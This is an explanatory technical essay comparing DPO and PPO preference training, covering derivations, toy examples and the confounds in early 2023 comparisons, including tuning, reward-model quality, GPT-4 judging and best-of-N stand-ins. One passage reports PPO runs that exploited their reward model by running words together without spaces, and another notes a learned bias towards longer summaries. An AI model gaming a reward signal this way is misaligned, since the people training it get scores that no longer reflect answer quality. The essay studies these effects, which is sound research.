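# Confounds and evaluation artifacts in early comparisons of DPO with PPO

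## How DPO and PPO train a model, and how they are compared

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO) are two ways to train a language model on human judgments about which of two answers is better. PPO, the older method, is a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes answers, a second network called a reward model scores them, and training adjusts the model to produce answers that score higher. DPO drops the reward model and trains on the judgments directly, much as one would train a classifier. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and reported that it matched or beat PPO on three tasks while being far simpler to run. Other groups later got the opposite result. Researchers have since disagreed about how much of the 2023 finding came from the algorithms and how much from the way the experiments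 were set up and scored.

In theory, DPO and PPO solve the same problem and should produce the same model.

### What the two methods share

DPO and PPO both start from a pretrained language model that has been fine-tuned on example answers, called the SFT (supervised fine-tuning) model. Both then use preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one a human preferred. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 such comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. These TL;DR data recur throughout the dispute.

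To connect labels with scores, both methods use the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another is preferred 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher is preferred 88% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both does not change them. The model is an idealization. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use it for most of their analysis in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* but concede that it is not a reasonable assumption for labels pooled from many raters.

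The two methods also share a goal, which is to earn a high reward without straying far from where training began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big(r(x,y)\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ is from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. One estimates it by sampling answers from $\pi$ and averaging the logarithm of $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ over them. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as $\pi$ gives more probability to answers that the reference model would rarely write. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) either fixed $\beta$ or adjusted it during training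 to hold the divergence at a target. As Stiennon and colleagues explain, the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model learned to score.

### PPO step by step

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. The procedure below is for language models and uses settings from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024), an open reproduction of the TL;DR work.

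1. Train the reward model. Copy the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and fit it to the preference pairs under Bradley–Terry.
2. Sample answers. The model in training, which starts as another copy of the SFT model, answers a batch of 512 prompts.
3. Score them. The reward model gives each answer one score, read at the token that marks the end of the text. An answer without that token gets a flat −1.
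4. Subtract the KL penalty. Each token costs $\beta$ (here 0.05) times the log ratio of its probability under the trained model and the reference model.
5. Estimate advantages. A value model, which starts from the reward model's weights, predicts at each token how the whole answer will turn out. The advantage is roughly the amount by which the outcome beat the prediction.
6. Update the model. Raise the probability of tokens with positive advantage, lower the others, make four passes over the batch, then go back to step 2. Huang and colleagues continued for a million answers.

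The last step contains the idea that gives PPO its name. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model sampled it, and let $A$ be its advantage. PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \epsilon = 0.2.$$

If $A$ is positive, the objective stops growing once $\rho$ reaches 1.2. If $A$ is negative and $\rho$ has risen to 1.3, the minimum picks the unclipped term, so the full correction applies. Without clipping, several passes over the same samples can badly degrade a model. Schulman and colleagues measured a score of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping limits how far the model moves from the one that generated the last batch, while the KL penalty separately limits how far it moves from the fixed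 reference model.

PPO leaves plenty of room for error. A run keeps three or four models in memory, and Huang and colleagues list more than twenty implementation details. Two of their runs with one-billion-parameter models reached a higher penalized reward than the others, yet a GPT judge chose the summaries from those two runs over the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The models had started running words together without spaces, which the reward model scored highly.

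### DPO in a few lines

DPO rests on the fact that the shared objective has a known solution. For any reward $r$, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. (To check this, rewrite the objective as $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$.) The formula is useless for direct calculation because $Z(x)$ runs over every possible answer. But one can solve it for the reward:

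$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it appears in both rewards and cancels. Put the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, ask for the weights under which the labels are most probable, and the DPO loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ follows:

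$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

Each of the two terms in the bracket is the implicit reward of an answer. DPO training needs only the probabilities that two models assign to existing text, so it involves no sampling and no value model.

Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the reference model gives the preferred answer in a pair a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −38. The trained model starts out identical to the reference model, so both log ratios are zero and the DPO loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. After some training, the log-probability of the preferred answer is −38 and that of the rejected answer is −43. The log ratios are now +2 and −5, so the implicit rewards are +0.2 and −0.5, and the margin between them is 0.7. Since $\sigma(0.7)=0.668$, the loss has fallen to 0.403. The pair's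 weight in the gradient, $\sigma(-0.7)$, has dropped from 0.5 to 0.332 because the model already orders the two answers correctly.

Now suppose that both answers had become less likely, with the log-probability of the preferred answer falling to −42 and that of the rejected answer to −47. The margin is again 0.7 and the loss again 0.403, but the model is now about seven times less likely to write the preferred answer than it was at the start. The lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair. Similarly, in the DPO runs of Huang and colleagues, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected answers generally fell.

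DPO in this form trains offline, on answers fixed in advance, while PPO trains online, on answers that the current model samples during training. DPO can also be run online by sampling new answers and using a reward model to choose the preferred ones. Comparing offline DPO with PPO therefore changes both the loss and the source of the answers.

### Why the two should agree

In theory, DPO and PPO share an optimum because DPO's loss is the reward model's loss after a change of variables. Fitting a reward model perfectly and then maximizing the penalized objective perfectly gives $\pi^*$, and minimizing the DPO loss perfectly gives the same policy in one step. The argument requires exact optimization, enough data, and a network flexible enough to represent the optimum.

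The last condition is easy to overlook. Rafailov and colleagues derive the solution over all possible distributions of answers, but a real network has a limited number of weights. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example in which DPO lowers the average reward as a result. Three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single adjustable number $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities in proportion to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At $\theta=0$ the answers are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Almost all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third, and the first usually wins. DPO can make the first answer more likely than the third only by raising $\theta$, which makes the second answer, the best of the three, less likely. At $\theta=0.5$ the average reward falls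 to 1.88. More labels of the same kind would not help. Reinforcement learning on the correct reward would have lowered $\theta$.

A reward model can be too limited as well, and then the advantage reverses. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out the four cases for unlimited data and perfect optimization:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
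|---|---|---|
| Language model can express the optimum | Both methods reach it | DPO does at least as well |
| Language model cannot | Reward model plus reinforcement learning does at least as well | Either can win |

DPO and PPO need enough preference pairs to determine the true reward if both are to find the truly best model. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods agree with each other regardless of the number of pairs, provided that the reward model and the language model can express the same reward functions and the language model can reach the optimum. With too few pairs, both results may be poor, but they should still match in quality.

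A loss fitted to few pairs can have many minimizers. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves that every solution PPO can find also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some minimizers of the DPO loss are not solutions PPO can find. In the paper's counter-example, the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and a third answer zero, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first answer was preferred to the second. Any model that never writes the second answer minimizes the DPO loss, including one that writes the third 90% of the time. PPO cannot arrive at that model, because the KL penalty would be infinite. This counter-example depends on the third answer having zero probability, whereas a real language model gives every string some probability. A reward model trained on that one comparison could also overrate the third answer.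 In practice, the methods still differ because PPO can sample answers missing from the dataset during training and apply the KL penalty to them, whereas DPO trains only on the answers in the dataset. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probability of such answers low.

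A separate reward model may also have a statistical advantage when data is finite. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only a few features of an answer affect its reward. A reward model can exploit that simplicity and needs far fewer pairs than DPO, whose target mixes the reward with the reference model's own probabilities. Similarly, Huang and colleagues trained DPO and an explicit reward model on the same pairs in the same order, and found that DPO's implicit reward was less accurate on held-out pairs at all three model sizes.

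A performance gap between the methods is still notable. In ordinary reinforcement learning, interaction brings in new information because the environment supplies the true reward. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that here the online method's reward model is trained on the same pairs as the offline method. Sampling therefore adds no human judgments. If one method performs better, either an assumption has failed in a way that hurts the other more, or the experiment treated the two unequally.

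### What a comparison has to hold fixed

Models are usually compared by win rate, the share of prompts on which a person or a language model (an LLM judge) prefers a model's answer to a baseline's, such as a human-written summary. Many studies also include best-of-N, which samples N answers from the SFT model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, with no reinforcement learning. Best-of-N shows what can be achieved with the reward model without PPO's optimization problems, but it requires generating N answers per query. When the experimenters know the true reward, they can also plot the reward-KL frontier, the highest reward each method reaches at each distance from the reference model. Tang and colleagues treat that distance as a budget, though it doesn't account for compute.

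To compare the algorithms fairly using these numbers, both runs should start from the same SFT model and learn from the same preference pairs. A weak reward model can make PPO's results worse, so the comparison has to account for the reward model's quality. Both methods should get equal tuning effort, which is hard to arrange when one has many more settings than the other. The ranking can also change with the decoding temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen, and with the judge and its instructions. Finally, the task has to be one on which a better method could score higher.

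Swamy and colleagues came close to this standard for the narrower question of online against offline training. They used the same DPO loss, SFT model, pairs and hyperparameters for both. The online version sampled 25 answers per prompt and trained on the best and worst of them, as scored by a reward model trained on the original pairs. They also spent a long time tuning offline DPO to avoid comparing against a weak baseline. Online training still did better on TL;DR, as judged by GPT-4o.

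Their study also includes an example of a confound, which is a difference between the compared runs, other than the algorithm, that could explain the result. One of their models received a round of online training after offline DPO, so it had taken more gradient steps than the offline model and might have been better for that reason alone. They therefore trained another offline model for twice as long, and the online model still performed better.

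An evaluation artifact is a difference in scores caused by how answers are measured, not by their quality. Stiennon and colleagues found that their PPO models learned to write longer summaries, and that length accounted for about a third of the gap between the largest PPO model and its supervised counterpart. When they controlled for length, labelers' preference for the PPO summaries over human-written ones dropped by about 5%, to roughly 65%. It is hard to say how much of that 5% was an artifact, since a longer summary may also cover more of the post.

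## Three readings of the first comparisons

Researchers have read the 2023 results in three ways. Some take them at face value and conclude that DPO does the same job as PPO at least as well and with much less effort. Others think that the PPO runs were poor and that PPO wins when it is run properly. A third group argued later, mostly from theory, that neither method is better in general, because the winner depends on what the reward model and the language model can represent.

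### DPO matches or beats PPO

The best-known evidence for DPO is a summarization experiment. Rafailov and colleagues started from GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They trained one copy with DPO and another with PPO, using the TL;DR preference pairs, and had GPT-4 compare each model's summaries with the human-written ones. At temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO, for which this was the best temperature, won 57%. As the temperature rose towards 1, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the base GPT-J model, while DPO's fell much less. This is a practical advantage because people often sample at temperatures above 0 to get varied answers.

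DPO's best win rate was also higher than that of best-of-N. Bad PPO tuning can't explain that result, though a weak reward model could.

Rafailov and colleagues then tested the two models on news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, with no further training. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summary to the reference summary 36% of the time at temperature 0 and 31% at temperature 0.25, against 26% and 23% for PPO. DPO did better even though PPO had trained on extra Reddit posts without preference labels, which DPO never used. The result is evidence that DPO generalized better to unfamiliar text, but both models lost to the reference summaries most of the time.

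With 500 test posts, for example, the standard error of the difference between two such win rates would be about three points. The four-point gap on TL;DR would then be weak evidence by itself, and the ten-point gap on news would be much stronger evidence.

The rest of the 2023 evidence also mostly favors DPO. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On a movie-review task with a known reward, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues had no working PPO model to compare with DPO.

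They also had an explanation for why PPO might fall short of an optimum that it shares with DPO. The quantity PPO maximizes can be written as the average of

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The middle term depends only on the prompt, so leaving it out doesn't change which model is best, but it does affect how noisy training is. Suppose every answer to some prompt scores between 9 and 10. If nothing is subtracted, each sampled answer gets a strong push upward, including the worst ones, and the differences between them only show over many samples. PPO's value model is meant to remove this noise, but it can also be hard to train. DPO doesn't need to estimate the term because it cancels. This is a good reason to expect DPO to do better in an ordinary run, and equally a reason to suspect that a poor PPO result reflects a poor run.

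DPO's lower compute requirements make the case for it even stronger. It runs fewer models than PPO and needs no sampling during training, and its loss takes only a few lines of code. Rafailov and colleagues reported their results after almost no tuning.

#### How DPO spread

The timing helped DPO. In *Lecture 6* of a course on training language models from human feedback, Nathan Lambert recalls that in May 2023 many groups were struggling to build open versions of the PPO pipeline, and that most open "aligned" models had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. Nobody found data and settings that made DPO work well until the autumn.

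Zephyr, from Hugging Face, was DPO's first big success. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B on synthetic dialogues and then applied DPO. Their preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four answers each, all scored by GPT-4. They used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations out of 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Llama2-Chat-70B, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored 6.86.

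Zephyr also beat a PPO-trained model of the same size, Xwin-LM 7B, which scored 6.19. But the two had different base models and data. Mistral's own instruction-tuned model, built on the same base as Zephyr, scored well above Xwin-LM without DPO, at 6.84, so the comparison is weak evidence about the algorithms.

A month later, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, applied the Zephyr recipe to models of up to 70 billion parameters. They chose DPO because it was simple to implement. Their Tülu 2 models gained 8 to 12 points on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Not all other abilities improved. At 70 billion parameters, the score on multilingual question answering fell from 53.6 to 35.8, which lowered the average over all tasks from 73.8 to 72.1. Only one open model still beat Tülu 2 on AlpacaEval,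 the 70-billion-parameter Xwin-LM, which was trained with PPO.

Zephyr and Tülu 2 therefore showed that DPO could produce strong models, not that it was better than PPO. GPT-4 had also scored the training data for both models and then graded their outputs, which may have inflated their results. Lambert, who worked on both projects, credited their success to the data and the search for good hyperparameters. In *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, a December 2023 post in the Interconnects newsletter, Lambert wrote that the breakthrough models used DPO largely by chance and cited two results less favorable to it. Starling's developers found no significant gain from DPO in preliminary experiments, though their starting model had already been through another kind of offline preference training. Nvidia found PPO slightly better on its HelpSteer data but ran DPO with a learning rate 18 times that used for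 Zephyr and Tülu 2, which suggests that poor tuning could put DPO at a disadvantage too.

DPO kept spreading anyway. In *Life after DPO*, Lambert (2024) expected its ease of use to lead to more DPO models than any other kind. That summer Meta gave it its strongest endorsement so far. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that Meta tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Unlike the Zephyr comparison, this one was made within a single laboratory that had the resources to run PPO well. But the paper reports the finding in one sentence, without scores or PPO settings. Meta's version of DPO also differed from the 2023 one. Meta trained in rounds, mainly on new preference pairs sampled from the best models of earlier rounds, so the data stayed close to what the model in training would write. It also left formatting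 tokens out of the loss and took steps to stop the probability of preferred answers from falling.

### PPO was undersold

Xu and colleagues wanted to explain why DPO was doing very well on academic benchmarks when the most successful products, ChatGPT and Claude, had by their account been trained with PPO. They argue that academic PPO runs were badly configured and that DPO has a basic flaw. After they enlarged the batches and made two other changes to training, their PPO beat DPO on every task they tried.

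Their dialogue result is a useful check on the TL;DR numbers. They trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO's answer won 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied. But against the dataset's own preferred answers, PPO won 57% of the time and DPO 55%. Rafailov and colleagues mainly measured win rates against a fixed baseline on TL;DR. Here, that method alone would have shown a gap of two points, compared with twelve in the direct comparison.

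Their theorem concerns the supposed flaw in DPO. Its first half, that every model PPO can find also minimizes the DPO loss, follows from the change of variables behind DPO. So if PPO can exploit an error in a reward model, DPO can in principle end up with the same bad language model, even without a separate reward model.

#### The three-answer example

The second half, that some minimizers of the DPO loss are out of PPO's reach, rests on the three-answer example, in which the first answer beat the second and the reference model never writes the third. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the three probabilities after training. The reference probabilities of the first two answers are equal and cancel, which leaves

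$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{a}{0.5}-\beta\log\frac{b}{0.5}\right)=\log\!\left(1+\Big(\frac{b}{a}\Big)^{\beta}\right).$$

The loss does not depend on the third probability, $c$. A model with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0 has a loss of 0.626 at $\beta=0.1$, and so does a model with 0.08, 0.02 and 0.9. The loss drops to zero when $b=0$, however small $a$ is, so a model that writes the third answer 90% of the time and the first 10% can minimize it.

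The only reason PPO can't reach that model is that the reference model gives the third answer zero probability. Real language models normally give every answer a nonzero probability, and Rafailov and colleagues assume this in their proof that DPO can represent any reward.

So let the reference probabilities be 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The DPO loss is unchanged, and the model that writes the third answer 90% of the time still minimizes it. Now PPO can get there too. It only needs a reward model that rates the third answer above the first by

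$$\beta\left(\log\frac{0.9}{0.01}-\log\frac{0.1}{0.495}\right)=0.61\quad\text{at }\beta=0.1.$$

The data don't rule this out, because the only comparison doesn't include the third answer. The error is also modest, since under Bradley–Terry a difference of 0.61 means predicting that people would choose the third answer over the first 65% of the time.

The same argument works for any number of answers. If the reference model and the trained model both give every answer some probability, the trained model is exactly what PPO would produce from the trained model's own implicit reward. If it minimizes the DPO loss, that reward also fits the pairs as well as possible. The two sets of solutions are then the same, and the second half of the theorem no longer holds. (Strictly, no finite reward makes $b$ exactly zero. With one comparison, both methods can only approach their minimum, which doesn't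 affect the argument.)

The KL penalty still offers limited protection. Each time the reference probability of the third answer falls by a factor of ten, the reward error needed to reach the bad model grows by $\beta\log 10$, or 0.23 here. A larger $\beta$ helps more, and at $\beta=0.5$ the error would have to be 3.05.

#### What survives

The remaining claim is about how the two methods behave in training, where PPO samples unseen answers and DPO does not. If a model drifts towards the third answer under PPO, the KL penalty on each sample of that answer is 0.45 by the time its probability reaches 0.9. DPO changes the third answer's probability only indirectly, by changing the probabilities of the other two.

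That by-product can be harmless. Suppose each answer has its own adjustable score and probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. A DPO step then raises the first score, lowers the second by the same amount and leaves the third unchanged. The probability of the third answer falls from 0.01 to about 0.001 once the other two scores have each moved by 3. In this setting, training from the reference model would never come near the bad solution, even though that solution minimizes the loss.

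Real networks share weights between answers, so an update on one pair can also change the probabilities of other answers. The simulation with eight prompts and eight answers is therefore better evidence than the three-answer example, because Xu and colleagues used small neural networks in it. The unseen answer that DPO made more likely had a reference probability well above zero. The reward model also overrated some unseen answers, and Xu and colleagues credit the KL penalty with keeping them rare under PPO. Competition between answers may also have helped, since PPO still lowers the probability of an overrated answer if the best answers have sufficiently higher rewards. This is a toy problem, and experiments are needed to determine whether language models behave the same way.

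### Neither method wins in general

This reading is based on a four-case analysis by Shi and colleagues, which assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimization. They judge a model by its average true reward minus the KL penalty. They call a reward model *misspecified* if it cannot express the true reward, and a language model misspecified if it cannot express the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Reinforcement learning does at least as well as DPO if only the language model is misspecified, and DPO does at least as well as reinforcement learning if only the reward model is.

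They use one small problem twice to show that these gaps can be real. Three answers have true rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the reference model picks each with probability 1/3. The ideal model would avoid the third answer.

The first case restricts the language model so that its probabilities must be proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The model can then make the third answer rarer only by favoring one of the good answers over the other. Reinforcement learning on the true reward does this, because moving to $\theta=2$ raises the average reward from 0.67 to 0.88, while the KL penalty at $\beta=0.1$ is only 0.07. DPO stays at $\theta=0$. People choose between the two good answers evenly and prefer each of them to the third equally often, so moving $\theta$ in either direction worsens the fit to the comparisons, however small $\beta$ is.

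If the restriction applies to the reward model instead of the language model, the reward model must score the third answer halfway between the other two. By the same symmetry, the best fit gives all three answers the same score, so PPO has nothing to optimize and stays at the reference model. DPO can now set the three probabilities freely. It learns that the third answer is worse and, at $\beta=0.1$, cuts its probability to about 1 in 44,000.

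When both models are misspecified but can express exactly the same rewards, offline DPO and the two-stage method tie again, and DPO with online sampling can beat both. When one model is more expressive, Shi and colleagues construct cases in which either method wins, so the more expressive model does not guarantee a better result. The outcome depends on which method learns the better reward, including the implicit reward that DPO learns.

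#### Which case applies to real models?

Shi and colleagues think that the language model usually has the harder job. A reward model needs to score only a finished answer. To reach the optimum, a language model has to get the probability of every token right along the way, and for that it needs a value $q$ for each token. At the last token, $q$ is the reward. At an earlier token $y_t$ it is

$$q(y_t)=\beta\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,e^{\,q(s)/\beta},$$

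where $s$ is the next token. The value therefore depends on everything the reference model might go on to write, as well as on the reward. This makes it likely that a language model is misspecified when a reward model of the same size is not, which favors PPO. But reward models are often not the same size. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's pairing of a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter language model, which could favor DPO.

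The same reasoning underlies the advantage Shi and colleagues found for reward models when data is limited and few features matter. If $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward, the error after $n$ comparisons shrinks like $(k\log d)/n$ for a reward model and like $d/n$ for DPO. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the reward model's error is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. But the faster rate requires an estimator that searches for the best set of $k$ features, which is impractical when there are many. For a practical estimator, they guarantee only $\sqrt{(k\log d)/n}$. Their proof that DPO can do no better than $d/n$ applies once $n$ exceeds roughly $d^2$, and in that range the practical estimator's guarantee is weaker than $d/n$. The theorem therefore makes a statistical advantage for reward models plausible, but doesn't establish one for reward models as people train them.

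They also tested the theory on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using another model's harmlessness score as the true reward. They weakened the language model by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. As the theory predicted, reinforcement learning did better with the true reward and the weakened language model, and DPO did better with the weakened reward model and the full language model. These runs used online DPO, so they don't directly test the offline method of 2023. In a separate experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, an explicit reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward when data was scarce.

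This theory only partly reconciles the earlier papers. Shi and colleagues suggest that DPO won in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments because the reward model was weak, and that PPO won in Xu and colleagues' experiments because the reward was perfect. But in the movie-review experiment that Shi and colleagues have in mind, DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the true reward. Perfect optimization of the true reward can never do worse than DPO, so PPO must have fallen short of its own optimum there. Xu and colleagues' reward was close to perfect in programming, where tests check the code, but in dialogue they used a learned reward model and PPO still did better.

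The theory makes it believable that both papers reported real differences. It is less useful for deciding what caused a particular result, because it is hard to check whether a six-billion-parameter model can express the optimum for Reddit summaries. Without knowing whether its conditions hold, we can make the theory fit almost any outcome.

### Where the readings part

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that studies of preference training differ in data, algorithms and evaluations all at once, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. The disagreement over the early comparisons is about tuning, data and reward models, judges, and tasks.

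Tuning is the most direct of these. If the first comparison understated PPO's performance, a better-tuned PPO run from the same SFT model and the same TL;DR pairs should close the four-point gap. The gap should remain after careful tuning of both methods if DPO is the better optimizer. Rafailov and colleagues say they did not meaningfully tune DPO's $\beta$ on TL;DR, so DPO might have had room to improve as well.

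A well-tuned PPO run can still fail if its reward model is poor. If neither method is better in general, the ranking should change with the quality of the reward model, even with the optimizer held fixed. DPO has a similar weakness in its preference pairs, which may differ greatly from the answers the model would write itself. Meta's practice of collecting new pairs in every round suggests this mismatch matters.

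GPT-4 judged both the headline win rates in Rafailov and colleagues and the direct dialogue comparison in Xu and colleagues, so its biases affect every reading. If GPT-4 favors longer answers or a certain style, part of a gap between DPO and PPO could be an artifact, and the bias could favor either method.

Finally, a fine-tuned model already writes short summaries of Reddit posts fairly well, so two methods of quite different strength might score almost the same on this task. Xu and colleagues found their most lopsided results in competitive programming, where a program either passes the tests or fails. But PPO could train directly on the test results there, an advantage it did not have on TL;DR.

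## Was PPO tuned as carefully as DPO?

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues handled the PPO baseline differently in each of three experiments. For movie reviews, they ran PPO themselves and tuned it at least as thoroughly as DPO. For Reddit summaries, they used a PPO model whose settings they did not publish. For dialogue, they tried another group's PPO model, could not get good answers from it, and compared DPO with best-of-N instead. The complaint that PPO was badly tuned is therefore much stronger for some results than for others.

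The concern that PPO was tuned less carefully than DPO is weakest for the movie-review experiment. Rafailov and colleagues ran both an off-the-shelf PPO implementation and their own version, with normalized rewards, 1,024 samples per step and further tuning. They tried four KL targets for PPO (3, 6, 9 and 12) and four values of $\beta$ for DPO (0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5). DPO still outperformed PPO, even when PPO used the true reward.

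### The missing dialogue baseline

The dialogue experiment used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) data. No standard SFT model existed for this data, so Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the preferred answers and then applied DPO. For PPO, they downloaded ppo_hh_pythia-6B, a public checkpoint from the examples for trlX, an open-source toolkit for reinforcement learning on language models. They found no prompt or sampling temperature at which the checkpoint did better than the base Pythia-2.8B model.

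Judging by its name, the checkpoint had about twice as many parameters as the base model it failed to beat. A working PPO run does not normally produce that result. Either the run had gone wrong, or the checkpoint needed a prompt format that Rafailov and colleagues didn't find, and the failure doesn't count against PPO as an algorithm in either case. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), who developed the toolkit, had more success. In *trlX*, they report that human annotators preferred their models, trained on TL;DR and on the helpfulness part of HH, to baselines about as often as in the original OpenAI and Anthropic work. This checkpoint may not have been one of those models, though.

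Rafailov and colleagues used best-of-128 as a "rough proxy for PPO-level performance" and did not claim that the broken checkpoint showed PPO to be weak. They argued that best-of-128 and PPO optimize the same reward function and that the TL;DR results supported the substitution. The 128 samples for each prompt came from the fine-tuned Pythia model, and DPO did as well as best-of-128 or better.

Best-of-128 has merits as a stand-in. It starts from the same fine-tuned model as DPO, which the public checkpoint did not, and a bad learning rate can't ruin it. It is also a strong method, so a DPO model that matches it with a single sample is impressive. If the scores of sampled answers follow a bell curve, the best of 128 averages about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. Performance had levelled off by 64 to 128 samples, so a larger N would have added little.

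But best-of-128 can only move so far from the model it samples from. An answer has to turn up among the 128 samples to be chosen, and the chance of that is at most 128 times the answer's original probability. No answer can therefore become more than 128 times as likely as before, and the KL divergence from the starting model is at most

$$\log 128-\frac{127}{128}\approx 3.9.$$

PPO has no such ceiling. In the two failed one-billion-parameter runs of Huang and colleagues, the divergence reached about 50 and 85. PPO can move far enough from the starting model to find answers that best-of-128 would almost never sample. This helps if the reward model is still accurate there, but PPO can end up much worse if it isn't. Using best-of-128 in place of PPO could therefore have made PPO look better or worse than it is.

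Best-of-128 also involves no learning. It searches again for every test prompt, whereas PPO has to adjust a network's weights so that it gives good answers to prompts it has never seen. The dialogue result therefore compares DPO with search under a reward model, and isn't direct evidence of how a competent PPO run would have done. Xu and colleagues later showed with Llama 2 7B that PPO can work on this data.

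### Who trained the summarization model?

That leaves TL;DR as the only 2023 task on which DPO was compared with a working PPO model trained on human preferences. Both models were fine-tuned from *openai_summarize_tldr_sft* (2023), a GPT-J model that CarperAI, the group behind trlX, had put online that January.

The PPO model is harder to trace. Rafailov and colleagues give no learning rate, batch size or KL coefficient for it. According to their statement of contributions, Archit Sharma led model training for summarization, Eric Mitchell trained the large DPO models, and Rafael Rafailov contributed "some of the PPO and reward learning baselines". The statement doesn't explicitly credit anyone with the large PPO model. It could have been CarperAI's *openai_summarize_tldr_ppo*, a public GPT-J checkpoint without a model card, but Rafailov and colleagues don't say whether they used it. Their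 PPO model was trained on extra Reddit posts without preference labels, which is consistent with CarperAI's trlX recipe but also with many ways they could have trained the model themselves.

The published settings of other groups at least give an idea of how widely PPO recipes varied:

| | Havrilla and colleagues, TL;DR | Huang and colleagues, TL;DR | Xu and colleagues, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
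| Answers per batch | at least 128 | 512 | 512 |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000003 | 0.00001 |
| KL coefficient | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The KL coefficients differ by a factor of 20, but this difference means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best possible model as halving the coefficient. Havrilla and colleagues divided their rewards by a running estimate of the standard deviation and trained only eight of the model's layers, which by itself limits how far the model can drift. They also warn that reinforcement learning is "notoriously brittle" and often needs extensive sweeps to find good settings.

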